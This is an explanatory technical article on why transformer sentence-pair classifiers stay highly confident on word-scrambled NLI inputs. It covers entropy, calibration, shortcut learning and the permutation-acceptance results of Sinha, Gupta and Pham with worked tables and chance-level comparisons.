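# Overconfidence of transformer language models on scrambled sentences: output entropy, calibration and shortcut learning

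## Sentence-pair classifiers, probabilities and entropy

A text classifier assigns a probability to every label on a fixed list and outputs the most probable one. It is overconfident when that probability is higher than the evidence in the text warrants, or higher than its accuracy. Around 2021, several research groups found a striking example in transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. These models often kept their answers to sentence-comparison problems after experimenters shuffled the words in each sentence. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) also examined the probabilities and found them concentrated on a single label. The models they tested, including RoBERTa and BART, date from 2019, but *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) returns to corrupted input with large language models.

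### Natural language inference

Most of these experiments use natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) explained the labels to their annotators with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." Given that premise, "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so the label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so the label is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because the dogs cannot be running and sitting at once.

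Three English datasets recur below.

- SNLI, the corpus of Bowman and colleagues, has 570,152 pairs. The premises are photo captions, and crowd workers wrote the hypotheses.
- MNLI has 433,000 pairs from ten genres, among them telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, kept five of the genres out of the training set, so that a model also faces unfamiliar kinds of text.
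- ANLI is hard by design. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid people over three rounds to write hypotheses that a BERT or RoBERTa model would mislabel, and showed them the model's probability for each label after every attempt.

The gold label is the one that human annotators gave the original pair. For the SNLI test data, five people labelled each pair, and a label needed at least three votes to become the gold label. All five agreed on 58% of the pairs checked this way. In one pair on which they disagreed, the premise describes a smiling woman in costume holding an umbrella, and the hypothesis describes a happy woman in a fairy costume. Three annotators chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction, so the gold label is "neutral". About 2% of the checked pairs had no majority, and Bowman and colleagues left these out of both training and evaluation. A classifier's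 training data therefore contain no pairs for which the correct answer is that no label fits.

### From language model to classifier

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set the pattern that the later transformers follow. The network is first pre-trained on billions of words of ordinary text, where it learns to predict 15% of the word pieces, most of them masked, from the words on both sides. Fine-tuning then turns the network into a classifier. The premise and the hypothesis go in as one sequence, with a special classification token in front and a separator between them. The network's final vector for the classification token passes through one new layer, which has a row of weights for each label, and training on labelled pairs adjusts all the parameters together. For the smaller BERT, with vectors of 768 numbers and three labels, the new layer adds 2,304 weights to the 110 million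 from pre-training.

RoBERTa has the same design as BERT, but Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, trained it for longer, on over 160GB of text instead of 16GB, and dropped a secondary task of predicting whether one passage follows another. BART adds a decoder, a second stack of layers that produces text from left to right. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, trained it to rebuild documents in which they had masked stretches of text and shuffled whole sentences. The words inside each sentence stayed in order, so BART was not directly trained to unscramble them. For classification, both halves of BART receive the sentence pair, and the decoder's last vector feeds the label layer. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters, 40% fewer than BERT, and was trained to reproduce BERT's output probabilities (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019, *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*).

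Each layer of a transformer computes a new vector for every word as a weighted average over all the words, with weights that depend on how well their vectors match. This calculation does not use word order, so without a separate signal for position the transformer would be "entirely invariant to sequence ordering" (*Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, 2018). *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) therefore added a positional encoding, a pattern of numbers specific to each place in the sequence, to each word's vector before the first layer. Word order is thus an input feature, and training determines how much weight it gets.

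Older sentence encoders build word order into their computation. A recurrent network processes the words one at a time, and its state after each word depends on its state after the word before. A BiLSTM is a pair of such networks, one running forwards and one backwards. A convolutional network slides a window along the sentence and responds to the arrangement of words inside it. *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (Conneau, Kiela and colleagues, 2017) compared seven encoders of these kinds. The best, a BiLSTM now known as InferSent, reached 84.5% on the SNLI test set. InferSent still loses some information about order, because for each of its 4,096 dimensions it keeps only the largest value that occurs anywhere in the sentence and discards that value's position.

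Besides handling word order differently from the transformers, these encoders start from fixed vectors for single words and have no language-model pre-training. They also encode the premise and the hypothesis separately and combine them only in the final classifier, whereas a transformer relates every word of one sentence to every word of the other from the first layer on. Any of these differences could affect behaviour, so comparing the two families does not by itself isolate the effect of recurrence or attention.

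### Logits, softmax and entropy

The label layer produces one raw score per label. These scores, the logits, can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into an output distribution, a set of probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of label i. Take logits of 4.57 for entailment, 0.69 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. Their exponentials are about 96.5, 2.0 and 1.0, and dividing each by the total of 99.5 gives (0.97, 0.02, 0.01).

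Confidence is the largest of these probabilities, here 0.97. Whether predictions made with confidence 0.97 are in fact right 97% of the time is a question of calibration. Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

H(p) = −Σ p ln p

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. It is zero when one label has all the probability. For three labels, its maximum is ln 3, about 1.10 nats, which it reaches when all three are equally probable. In the example above, the three terms are 0.030, 0.078 and 0.046, which add up to about 0.15 nats.

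| Output distribution | Confidence | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| (0.60, 0.40, 0.00) | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.33 | 1.10 |

Two rows of the table have the same confidence, 0.60, but different entropies. The row with 0.95 nats matches the five votes on the woman with the umbrella, where all three labels received votes. A vote of three to two would give 0.67 nats, because the third label received none. When confidence is close to 1, the way the remaining probability is divided has little effect on entropy. At a confidence of 0.97, the entropy is between 0.13 and 0.16 nats however the remaining 0.03 is divided, so an entropy of about 0.15 can be read as roughly 97% on one label. Neither confidence nor entropy depends on whether that label is correct.

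Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, divided all the logits by a single number, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature of 2 turns (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) into about (0.80, 0.12, 0.08) and raises the entropy from 0.15 to 0.63 nats. The ranking of the labels by probability doesn't change, so the prediction stays the same.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of −5.43, −9.31 and −10 produce the same 0.97 as the logits in the example. If a strange input lowered all three logits by the same amount, the probabilities would not show it. The probabilities must also add up to 1 over the available labels, so a three-way NLI classifier has no output that means "this is not a sentence". "Neutral" does not mean this either, since it describes a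 relation between two meaningful sentences. The nearest signal is an even spread of probability across the labels, but a well-formed pair that is hard to classify could produce the same spread.

### Bags of words and shortcuts

A bag of words records which words a text contains and how often each occurs, but not their order. Bowman and colleagues built a classifier that used only this information, adding up the word vectors in each sentence and comparing the two sums. It scored 75.3% on SNLI, where guessing gives about 33%, while an LSTM recurrent network scored 77.6%. Williams and colleagues found a similarly small gap on MNLI, where a bag of words scored 64.8% and a BiLSTM 66.9%. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so such a classifier gives every scrambled version of a pair the same logits as the original, and therefore the same confidence and entropy.

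A classifier can label most SNLI pairs correctly without using word order, but not all. In one pair, the premise describes a German shepherd biting a man who is wearing arm padding, and the hypothesis is "A man bit a dog". Every model that Bowman and colleagues tested, including the recurrent ones, wrongly predicted entailment.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups failures of this sort under the name "shortcut learning". A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data and on test data of the same kind, but fails when the easy cue it relies on no longer indicates the right answer. In one simple example, an image classifier recognises cows on grass but fails when a cow appears on a beach. Most cows in the training photographs stood on grass, and the network had learned to detect the grass. Ordinary test photographs could not have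 revealed this because they also show cows on grass.

NLI datasets also contain shortcuts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that ELECTRA-Small, a small transformer, reached 89.4% on SNLI with both sentences and 61.6% when trained on the hypothesis alone. Nobody can tell whether a premise entails a hypothesis without seeing the premise, so the 28 points above chance must come from regularities in how the crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. The model trained on both sentences could have used the same regularities, but these results don't show that it did.

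### What to output for a scrambled sentence

Scrambling seems well suited to exposing shortcuts because it destroys word order but keeps every word. However, Geirhos and colleagues require a good test on unfamiliar data to have a well-defined intended solution, and they give white noise as an example of an input without one. "Field running two through dogs are a" may be closer to white noise than to a photo of a cow on a beach, which does have an intended solution. When the hypothesis is just as jumbled, it is unclear what a good classifier should output.

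Sinha and colleagues start from the view in formal semantics that a sentence's meaning consists of the conditions under which it is true. A scrambled sentence has no such conditions, so it neither entails nor contradicts anything, and the task is "technically undefined". They describe three hypothetical models. Model A treats scrambled sentences as meaningless and always outputs "neutral". Model B cannot interpret them and assigns each label a probability of one third. Model C ignores the scrambling and outputs the same label as for the original, much like a bag-of-words model.

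They prefer something like Model B, writing that "an ideal model would be ambivalent" about such input, which means an entropy near 1.10 nats. But if Model A gave "neutral" nearly all the probability, its entropy would be near zero, even though it could arguably have detected that the sentence was broken. Low entropy alone does not distinguish it from Model C, so one also has to check which label got the probability.

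Scrambling often leaves some evidence about the label, but the case for ambivalence also assumes that it leaves none. Someone who sees "dogs", "running" and "field" in one scrambled sentence and "animals" and "outdoors" in the other can reasonably guess entailment. If the classifier's job is to estimate the label of the original sentences, an even three-way split would be underconfident. How far the probability of entailment should rise above one third then depends on how informative the words are without their order.

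## How the scrambled test sentences are made and which labels models give them

Sinha and colleagues gave six NLI classifiers a hundred scrambled versions of every test pair and counted how often each classifier still chose the gold label. Three are transformers (RoBERTa-large, BART-large and DistilBERT), and the other three are InferSent, a BiLSTM and a convolutional network. In the best-known result, RoBERTa chose the gold label for at least one scrambled version of 98.7% of the pairs, but blind guessing would score even higher on this measure. Other measures from the same experiment give firmer evidence that the classifiers often keep their answers.

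### The scrambling procedure

All six models were trained on MNLI pairs in normal word order until they were about as accurate as in their original publications. Only the test pairs were scrambled. For each pair, a program made 100 different versions by shuffling the words of the premise and the hypothesis separately, so that no word stayed in its original position. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the gold label of the unscrambled pair.

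RoBERTa predicts entailment for the MNLI premise "Boats in daily use lie within feet of the fashionable bars and restaurants." and the hypothesis "There are boats close to bars and restaurants." It also predicts entailment when the premise is scrambled to "restaurants and use feet of fashionable lie the in Boats within bars daily." and the hypothesis to "bars restaurants are There and to close boats." Every word has moved, but the full stops are still at the end, and "Boats" and "There" still have the capital letters that show they once came first.

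Short sentences have too few rearrangements for this test. Five different words have only 44 orders in which every word moves, while six have 265. Sinha and colleagues therefore dropped every pair in which either sentence had five or fewer tokens, where a token is roughly a word or punctuation mark. That left 6,655 of the 9,815 pairs in MNLI's matched development set, which covers the same five genres as the training data. Only 3,671 of SNLI's 9,824 test pairs remained, so the SNLI results describe a minority of unusually long examples. The selection probably doesn't exaggerate the effect, because among pairs that the transformers labelled correctly in normal order, the shorter ones had slightly higher acceptance.

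### Four measures of permutation acceptance

A model "accepts" a scrambled version when it gives that version the gold label. For each pair, let *a* be the share of the 100 versions that the model accepts. The general measure, Ω_x, is the share of pairs for which *a* is greater than some threshold x. Sinha and colleagues mostly use two thresholds, and add two averages of *a*:

- Ω_max is the share of pairs with at least one accepted version.
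- Ω_rand is the share of pairs with more than one third of their versions accepted.
- P^c is the average of *a* over the pairs that the model labels correctly in normal order.
- P^f is the average of *a* over "flipped" pairs, which the model gets wrong in normal order but right in at least one scrambled version.

A small invented test set, with six pairs and six scrambled versions of each, shows how the measures differ.

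| Pair | Prediction in normal order | Accepted versions (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 6 |
| 2 | right | 4 |
| 3 | right | 3 |
| 4 | right | 1 |
| 5 | wrong | 2 |
| 6 | wrong | 0 |

The model gets four of the six pairs right in normal order, an accuracy of 67%. Five pairs have at least one accepted version, so Ω_max is 83%. Ω_rand is 50%, because only pairs 1 to 3 have more than one third of their versions accepted (pair 5 has exactly one third). P^c is 58%, the average share of accepted versions for pairs 1 to 4. P^f is 33%, the share for pair 5 alone. Pair 6 has no accepted version, so it is not a flip and is left out of the average. If it counted as a zero, P^f would be 17%.

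This model labels 16 of the 36 scrambled versions correctly, or 44%. Scrambling makes it much less accurate, but Ω_max is higher than its accuracy on sentences in normal order.

The three hypothetical models from the previous section would produce different results. Model A, which answers "neutral" to every scrambled pair, would accept all versions of the neutral pairs and none of the others. Its Ω_max and Ω_rand would both equal the share of neutral pairs, which cannot be much above a third because the most common label covers 36.5% of MNLI's matched test set, according to Williams and colleagues.

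Model B spreads its probability evenly across the labels. If it then picks a label at random, it accepts about a third of the versions of any pair. Model C, the bag of words, gives every version of a pair the same label, so its Ω_max and Ω_rand would both equal its ordinary accuracy, its P^c would be 100%, and its P^f would be zero.

### Results on MNLI

The table gives percentages for the matched MNLI pairs. The six trained models come from Sinha and colleagues. The last two rows are calculations for comparison, and the bag-of-words row is based on the 64.8% accuracy that Williams and colleagues measured on the matched test set.

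| Classifier | Accuracy, normal order | Ω_max | Ω_rand | P^c | P^f | Accuracy, scrambled (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 90.6 | 98.7 | 79.4 | 70.7 | 38.3 | 67–68 |
| BART-large | 90.2 | 98.9 | 78.4 | 68.9 | 39.3 | 66 |
| DistilBERT | 80.0 | 96.8 | 77.9 | 77.5 | 34.3 | 68–69 |
| InferSent | 65.8 | 90.4 | 71.2 | 84.2 | 35.9 | 64–68 |
| BiLSTM | 66.2 | 92.5 | 71.1 | 80.0 | 35.1 | 62–65 |
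| ConvNet | 63.1 | 92.6 | 68.4 | 77.3 | 34.0 | 59–61 |
| Bag of words | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 100 | 0 | 64.8 |
| Random guessing | 33.3 | 100 | 48 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The last column estimates how often each model is right on a single scrambled version. For RoBERTa, the estimate applies the rate P^c to 90.6% of the pairs and the rate P^f to the flipped pairs. Most entries are ranges because the exact number of flipped pairs isn't known. The estimate assumes that the accuracy and acceptance figures refer to the same pairs.

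On these estimates, scrambling lowers RoBERTa's accuracy by about 23 points. It is still twice as accurate as chance, but only slightly more accurate than a bag-of-words classifier. RoBERTa leads InferSent by 25 points on text in normal order, but by about three at most on scrambled text. Much of RoBERTa's advantage therefore seems to depend on normal word order. The drop does not necessarily mean that RoBERTa used word order to work out what each sentence says, since scrambled text is also unlike its training data and might disrupt its processing for that reason.

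Sinha and colleagues describe the models as "largely invariant" to word order, which fits InferSent better than RoBERTa. For pairs that each model labels correctly in normal order, RoBERTa gives a different answer to about 29% of the scrambled versions and InferSent to about 16%. By this measure the transformer is more sensitive to word order, even though its Ω_max is higher.

### What random guessing would score

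Ω_max gives a model 100 attempts at each pair and needs only one success. A random guesser misses the gold label with probability 2/3 each time, so its chance of missing it 100 times in a row is

(2/3)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸

Its Ω_max is therefore practically 100%, and it would need only eleven attempts to pass RoBERTa's 98.7%. Sinha and colleagues write that rearranging the words can raise accuracy from about 90% to 98.7%, but nobody could obtain that accuracy in practice. As they acknowledge when discussing ANLI, one would have to know the gold label in advance to choose the scrambled version that produces it.

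The small shortfall from 100% is better evidence that RoBERTa behaves consistently than the high score is. For about 87 of the 6,655 pairs (1.3%), RoBERTa missed the gold label in all 100 scrambled versions. Random guessing would almost certainly not do that for even one pair. Something that scrambling doesn't change, most likely the words themselves, must be what repeatedly leads RoBERTa to the same wrong answers.

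Ω_rand is a more demanding measure. Its chance level, by the binomial distribution, is about 48% rather than one third, because a guesser with 100 attempts averages 33.3 successes and needs at least 34 to pass the threshold. RoBERTa's 79.4% and the convolutional network's 68.4%, the lowest of the six on MNLI, are both clearly above chance. With the threshold at its maximum, Sinha and colleagues found that models accepted all 100 versions of more than 10% of the MNLI and SNLI pairs, which guessing can't explain. For InferSent and DistilBERT the share was more than 25%.

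P^c is perhaps the easiest of the four to interpret, because its chance level is one third and it doesn't depend on a threshold. RoBERTa's 70.7% means that when the model labels a pair correctly, it gives the same label to about 70% of that pair's scrambled versions, on average.

### Flipped answers

All six models in the table have a P^f between 34% and 40%, whereas a bag-of-words model would have a P^f of zero. Even a single flip shows that a model uses more than word counts, so Model C does not exactly describe any of them.

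A flip doesn't show that the model understood the jumbled pair better than the original. If scrambling made the model choose a new label at random, it would choose the gold label a third of the time, which is close to what happened. RoBERTa's average of 38.3% is a little higher, but it leaves out wrongly labelled pairs with no accepted version. Counting those pairs as zeros could lower it to about 33%.

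These numbers best fit a classifier that relies heavily on the words and whose answer also changes with their order, often in no useful way. More recent models can also do well without word order. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested whether reasoning models could extract the answers to competition mathematics problems from written-out reasoning with its words shuffled. The models scored 62% to 90% with shuffled words, but under 3% when random words replaced the originals.

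### Harder pairs and another language

The same RoBERTa model, trained only on MNLI, gives very different results on ANLI, whose annotators wrote pairs to fool such models. The Chinese results in the last row come from a RoBERTa model trained on Chinese pairs. All figures are percentages from Sinha and colleagues.

| Test set for RoBERTa-large | Accuracy, normal order | Ω_max | Ω_rand | P^c | P^f |
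|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI test | 88.3 | 98.8 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 40.7 |
| ANLI round 1 | 45.6 | 89.7 | 36.4 | 39.2 | 28.6 |
| ANLI round 2 | 27.1 | 88.9 | 35.9 | 46.5 | 29.2 |
| ANLI round 3 | 26.8 | 90.2 | 39.7 | 48.0 | 30.8 |
| OCNLI (Chinese) | 78.4 | 98.8 | 77.3 | 72.6 | 33.9 |

On ANLI's first round, Ω_max is almost twice the accuracy. But RoBERTa's Ω_max is below the 100% that guessing would reach, and its Ω_rand is below 48% in all three rounds. Combining P^c and P^f as before gives an accuracy of about 31% to 33% on scrambled first-round pairs, which is no better than chance and well below the 45.6% in normal order. These comparisons with chance make it hard to defend Sinha and colleagues' description of the gap between Ω_max and accuracy as "drastically increased cross-dataset generalization".

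Scrambling appears to help in the second and third rounds, where accuracy rises from about 27% to between 31% and 35%. This is probably because RoBERTa starts below chance. The annotators had looked for hypotheses that models of this kind mislabel, and shuffling the words partly undoes that selection.

The other five models show a similar pattern on ANLI. Their Ω_max ranges from 66% for InferSent in the second round to 93% for BART in the third, and Ω_rand is below 48% for every model in every round. The strong tendency to keep the gold label under scrambling therefore applies to MNLI and SNLI, where the models were accurate to begin with. On ANLI, the models had far fewer correct answers to keep. RoBERTa and BART kept less than half of them on a typical shuffle, while the other four models mostly kept more than half.

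The Chinese test uses *OCNLI* (Hu, Richardson and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of about 56,000 sentence pairs. Native speakers wrote the hypotheses in Chinese, so these sentences don't carry over English word order from translation. RoBERTa's acceptance scores are close to its MNLI scores, so the effect is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of English. The older networks also behave fairly similarly to how they do in English. InferSent has an Ω_max of 93.1% and an Ω_rand of 61.5%, and the BiLSTM has 96.3% and 61.1%. The convolutional network reached only 75.2% and 42.6%, but it had barely learned the task. Its accuracy on sentences in normal order was 40.7%, while always answering "neutral" gives about 38%.

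OCNLI is also less independent of MNLI because, although it is in Chinese, it has a very similar supply of shortcuts. Hu and colleagues followed MNLI's annotation procedure closely, and a RoBERTa model that saw only the hypotheses still scored 65.7% on their development set. The comparable figure for MNLI is 62%.

### Scrambling only the hypothesis

Sinha and colleagues scrambled both the premise and the hypothesis in their main experiment, but they also tried scrambling only the hypothesis. On MNLI and SNLI, Ω_max for RoBERTa and BART hardly changed, which is unsurprising because it was already close to its maximum. The average share of accepted versions, which is more informative, went up. On ANLI, Ω_max was lower with the premise intact.

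The higher share could mean that an intact premise supplies useful information, or that the input looks more like the training data and disturbs the model less. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### What the labels leave out

All these measures use only the label with the highest probability. Suppose two classifiers each accept 71 of a pair's 100 scrambled versions, but one always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.40 and the other 0.97. Their acceptance scores are identical, even though the first is close to the ambivalence that Sinha and colleagues want from a model and the second is nearly certain.

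The flips are ambiguous for the same reason. A model might be close to a three-way tie on scrambled text, so that small changes in word order change its label, or it might switch from near-certainty about one label to near-certainty about another. A sensible classifier could also have high acceptance if it used the words as weak evidence, without being confident in its labels. By the estimate above, RoBERTa matches the gold label on about two thirds of scrambled MNLI versions, so an average confidence of around 0.67 would match its accuracy.

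## How confident transformers are on scrambled sentences, and how recurrent and convolutional models compare

Transformers are almost as confident about scrambled sentences as about normal ones. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, shuffled the words of MNLI hypotheses and found that RoBERTa's average confidence fell only from 98.3% to 94.9%, even though RoBERTa changed its label for about one pair in five. The evidence that recurrent and convolutional networks are less confident is weaker. It comes mainly from an entropy comparison by Sinha and colleagues, in which those networks were also much less accurate and had no language-model pre-training.

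### Entropy for the six classifiers

Sinha and colleagues used entropy to check whether their classifiers had matched the gold labels of scrambled pairs by luck. They reasoned that a lucky guess would have high entropy, because the model would have spread its probability almost evenly over the three labels. For each model, they took the scrambled versions that had received the gold label, averaged the entropy of the outputs, and showed the results in box plots.

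On MNLI and SNLI, all three transformers had low entropy, and BART's outputs were the most skewed towards a single label. InferSent, the BiLSTM and the convolutional network had higher entropy, which led Sinha and colleagues to write that "there is some benefit to being a worse model". Their text gives no entropy values, so readers can only estimate the gap from the plots.

They also considered whether model size caused the low entropy. DistilBERT has about a fifth as many parameters as RoBERTa-large and is ten points less accurate on MNLI, but its entropy was very similar. A transformer therefore doesn't need to be large to be this confident. But DistilBERT was pre-trained as a language model, so its results can't show how confident a transformer would be without pre-training.

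The plots separate the pairs that the model labelled correctly in normal order from the flipped pairs. For the flipped pairs, entropy would show whether the model was close to a tie between labels or had confidently switched to a new answer, but the text doesn't describe how the two groups differ.

### Outputs missing from the plots

RoBERTa and InferSent each give the gold label to about two thirds of the scrambled versions of MNLI examples, by the estimate in the previous section. The plots therefore leave out roughly a third of each model's outputs.

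Every output in the plots matches the gold label, so the model's accuracy on them is 100%, and a confidence of 0.97 is not too high by that standard. The model can only appear overconfident relative to the gold label if the average also includes outputs that don't match it.

The selection probably also lowers the plotted entropy. When the model is close to a tie, a small change in word order can push it to a wrong label, which excludes the output from the plots. Confident predictions of the gold label are always included. If the excluded third had much higher entropy, the transformers' average entropy over all scrambled text could be well above what the plots show.

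Sinha and colleagues also do not report entropy for the unscrambled pairs, so their comparison shows which models had low entropy on scrambled text but not how much scrambling raised it.

### Confidence over all predictions

Gupta and colleagues filled both gaps for transformers by averaging confidence over every prediction, whether or not the label had changed, and reporting it for normal text too. Their main model was RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of RoBERTa. They changed only one text in each pair, which for NLI was the hypothesis. They sorted its words alphabetically, reversed them, or shuffled them until no two words that were neighbours in the original were still together. Crowd workers judged 94% of the shuffled sentences incomprehensible, compared with 8% of the unaltered ones.

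In one MNLI example, the premise recommends making some crucial distinctions when reviewing a certain history. The hypothesis is "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past." RoBERTa predicted entailment with probability 0.99. With the words of the hypothesis in alphabetical order, "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the", it still predicted entailment with probability 0.97.

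The table gives percentages for five datasets. The task in QQP and MRPC is to decide whether two texts are paraphrases, and the task in SST-2 is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. These three datasets have two labels each, so confidence can't go below 50%.

| RoBERTa-base | MNLI | SNLI | QQP | MRPC | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, normal order | 98.3 | 98.4 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 99.8 |
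| Confidence, sorted | 94.9 | 93.2 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
| Confidence, reversed | 94.2 | 89.2 | 98.9 | 97.7 | 99.3 |
| Confidence, shuffled | 94.9 | 92.5 | 98.8 | 97.7 | 99.2 |
| Agreement, sorted | 79.1 | 82.6 | 88.3 | 81.1 | 83.3 |
| Agreement, reversed | 76.9 | 75.1 | 86.8 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Agreement, shuffled | 79.4 | 81.1 | 88.4 | 80.4 | 84.8 |

Agreement is the share of examples whose predicted label stays the same. It falls to between 75% and 88%, while confidence mostly stays above 92%.

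The MNLI figure also limits how high the entropy can be. For three labels and a confidence of c, entropy is highest when the remaining probability is divided equally between the other two labels:

H ≤ −c ln c − (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/2)

At c = 0.949 the right-hand side is about 0.24 nats. It is a concave function of c, so the average entropy of many outputs can't exceed its value at their average confidence. The average entropy over all shuffled hypotheses was therefore at most 0.24 nats, about a fifth of the maximum of 1.10. This means transformers' entropy is low even when the misses are included, at least when the premise is intact.

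Scrambling did change RoBERTa's probabilities. On MNLI, the share left for the two other labels rose from 1.7% to 5.1%. On SNLI it rose from 1.6% to 7.5%, and to nearly 11% for reversed hypotheses. The outputs therefore contain some information about whether the sentence is in order, even though the probabilities remain far from an even split. On QQP the change was only about 0.1 percentage points.

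Model size made little difference. For shuffled MNLI hypotheses, average confidence was 94.3% for BERT-base, 95.0% for BERT-large, 94.9% for RoBERTa-base and 94.0% for RoBERTa-large. The larger version of each model kept its label after shuffling slightly more often, but was not consistently more confident. This agrees with Sinha and colleagues' conclusion from DistilBERT.

BERT-base's average confidence fell to 79% when Gupta and colleagues deleted the half of the hypothesis that least influenced the prediction. The other three models stayed above 93%.

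Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, found similarly small changes on a wider set of tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. They shuffled one sentence in each example and averaged the results over ten shuffles and three models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT). They used only examples that the model had labelled correctly in normal order, split equally between the two labels.

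| Task | Question for the classifier | Confidence, normal | Confidence, shuffled | Labels kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Does the passage entail the sentence? | 0.81 | 0.80 | 75.7 |
| QQP | Do the two questions mean the same? | 0.98 | 0.96 | 83.2 |
| MRPC | Are the two sentences paraphrases? | 0.91 | 0.89 | 83.9 |
| SST-2 | Is the review positive or negative? | 0.99 | 0.96 | 84.0 |
| QNLI | Does the passage answer the question? | 0.98 | 0.96 | 89.4 |
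| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatically acceptable? | 0.93 | 0.95 | 50.7 |

Shuffling lowered confidence by an average of two points on the first five tasks. Confidence was lowest on RTE, but it was already low there before the shuffling, and the three models were right on only 64% to 72% of RTE's normal examples. Across these five tasks, a classifier's confidence on scrambled text seems to depend mostly on its confidence on normal text.

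### Confident answers that change

A model can have a low average entropy and still give different answers for different scrambled versions of the same sentence pair. For example, a classifier could give 71 of a pair's 100 scrambled versions the output (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) and the other 29 the output (0.02, 0.97, 0.01). This split is based on RoBERTa-large's P^c of about 71% on MNLI. Each output has an entropy of 0.15 nats, so the mean entropy is also 0.15 nats.

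Averaging the probabilities first gives a different result. The pooled probability of the first label is

0.71 × 0.97 + 0.29 × 0.02 ≈ 0.69

and the other two labels get 0.30 and 0.01. The entropy of this pooled distribution is 0.66 nats, more than four times the mean entropy. If the 29 versions were divided equally between the two other labels, it would be 0.83 nats.

The general relation is

H(p̄) = (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ) + D

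where K is the number of scrambled versions, pₖ is the output for version k, and p̄ is the average of all the outputs. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the single outputs from p̄, a measure of how much they differ from it. It is zero only if every version gets the same output. Pooled entropy therefore combines the model's uncertainty about each version with the disagreement between versions, and mean entropy leaves the disagreement out.

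| Outputs for 100 scrambled versions | Mean entropy (nats) | Pooled entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All versions (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 71 versions firmly for one label, 29 firmly for another | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| All versions (0.69, 0.30, 0.01) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| About a third of the versions firmly for each label | 0.15 | 1.10 |

The last row describes a model that picks a label at random for every version and gives it a probability of 0.97. This model matches the gold label only by luck, but its mean entropy is as low as in the first row. Low entropy therefore doesn't rule out lucky guesses, and the evidence against luck has to come from the acceptance rates.

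The 71% is an average over pairs that differ widely. When RoBERTa accepts all 100 versions of a pair, label disagreement adds nothing to the pooled entropy, so other pairs must be less stable than the 71-to-29 example.

The example also assumes that the model is as confident about the 29 versions as about the 71. The plots by Sinha and colleagues can't confirm this, because they would show only the 71. The figures from Gupta and colleagues provide a partial check. RoBERTa-base kept its label for 79.4% of shuffled MNLI hypotheses and changed it for 20.6%, with an average confidence of 94.9% overall. Even if the unchanged predictions all had a confidence of 100%, they would account for only 79.4 of the 94.9 points. The changed predictions have to supply the remaining 15.5 points, which requires an average confidence of at least

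15.5 / 20.6 ≈ 75%

If the unchanged predictions had the same average confidence as predictions on normal text, 98.3%, the changed ones would average about 82%. RoBERTa was probably less confident in its changed predictions than in the others. But most of the changed predictions can't have been near-ties, because confidence is about 50% in a near-tie between two labels and well below 50% in a near-tie between three.

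So the model's confidence changes less under shuffling than its answer does. RoBERTa-large's acceptance rate is too low for a probability of 0.95 on one scrambled version to mean that another shuffle of the same words would almost always get the same label. Averaging the outputs over many shuffles would give a probability that reflects these changes of label, but it would require many more runs of the model.

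### A task with a label for scrambled text

CoLA is the exception in the results from Pham and colleagues. Its classifiers decide whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and they labelled most shuffled sentences "unacceptable". Half of the test sentences were already unacceptable before shuffling, so accuracy against the original labels fell to about 50%. Average confidence rose from 0.93 to 0.95.

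For instance, a RoBERTa classifier labelled "Medea denied poisoning the phoenix" acceptable with probability 0.99 and "Medea phoenix poisoning the denied" unacceptable with probability 0.96. It assigned a probability of only 0.53 to "acceptable" for "poisoning the phoenix denied Medea", which has the structure of an English sentence but an odd meaning.

Low entropy is appropriate here because a shuffled sentence is nearly always ungrammatical, and the classifier has a label for ungrammatical sentences.

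The CoLA result also makes it unlikely that the pre-trained networks lack the information to tell scrambled text from normal text. Each of the three models started from the same pre-trained weights for every task. On CoLA, fine-tuning taught them to use word order because the training data include sentences labeled as ungrammatical.

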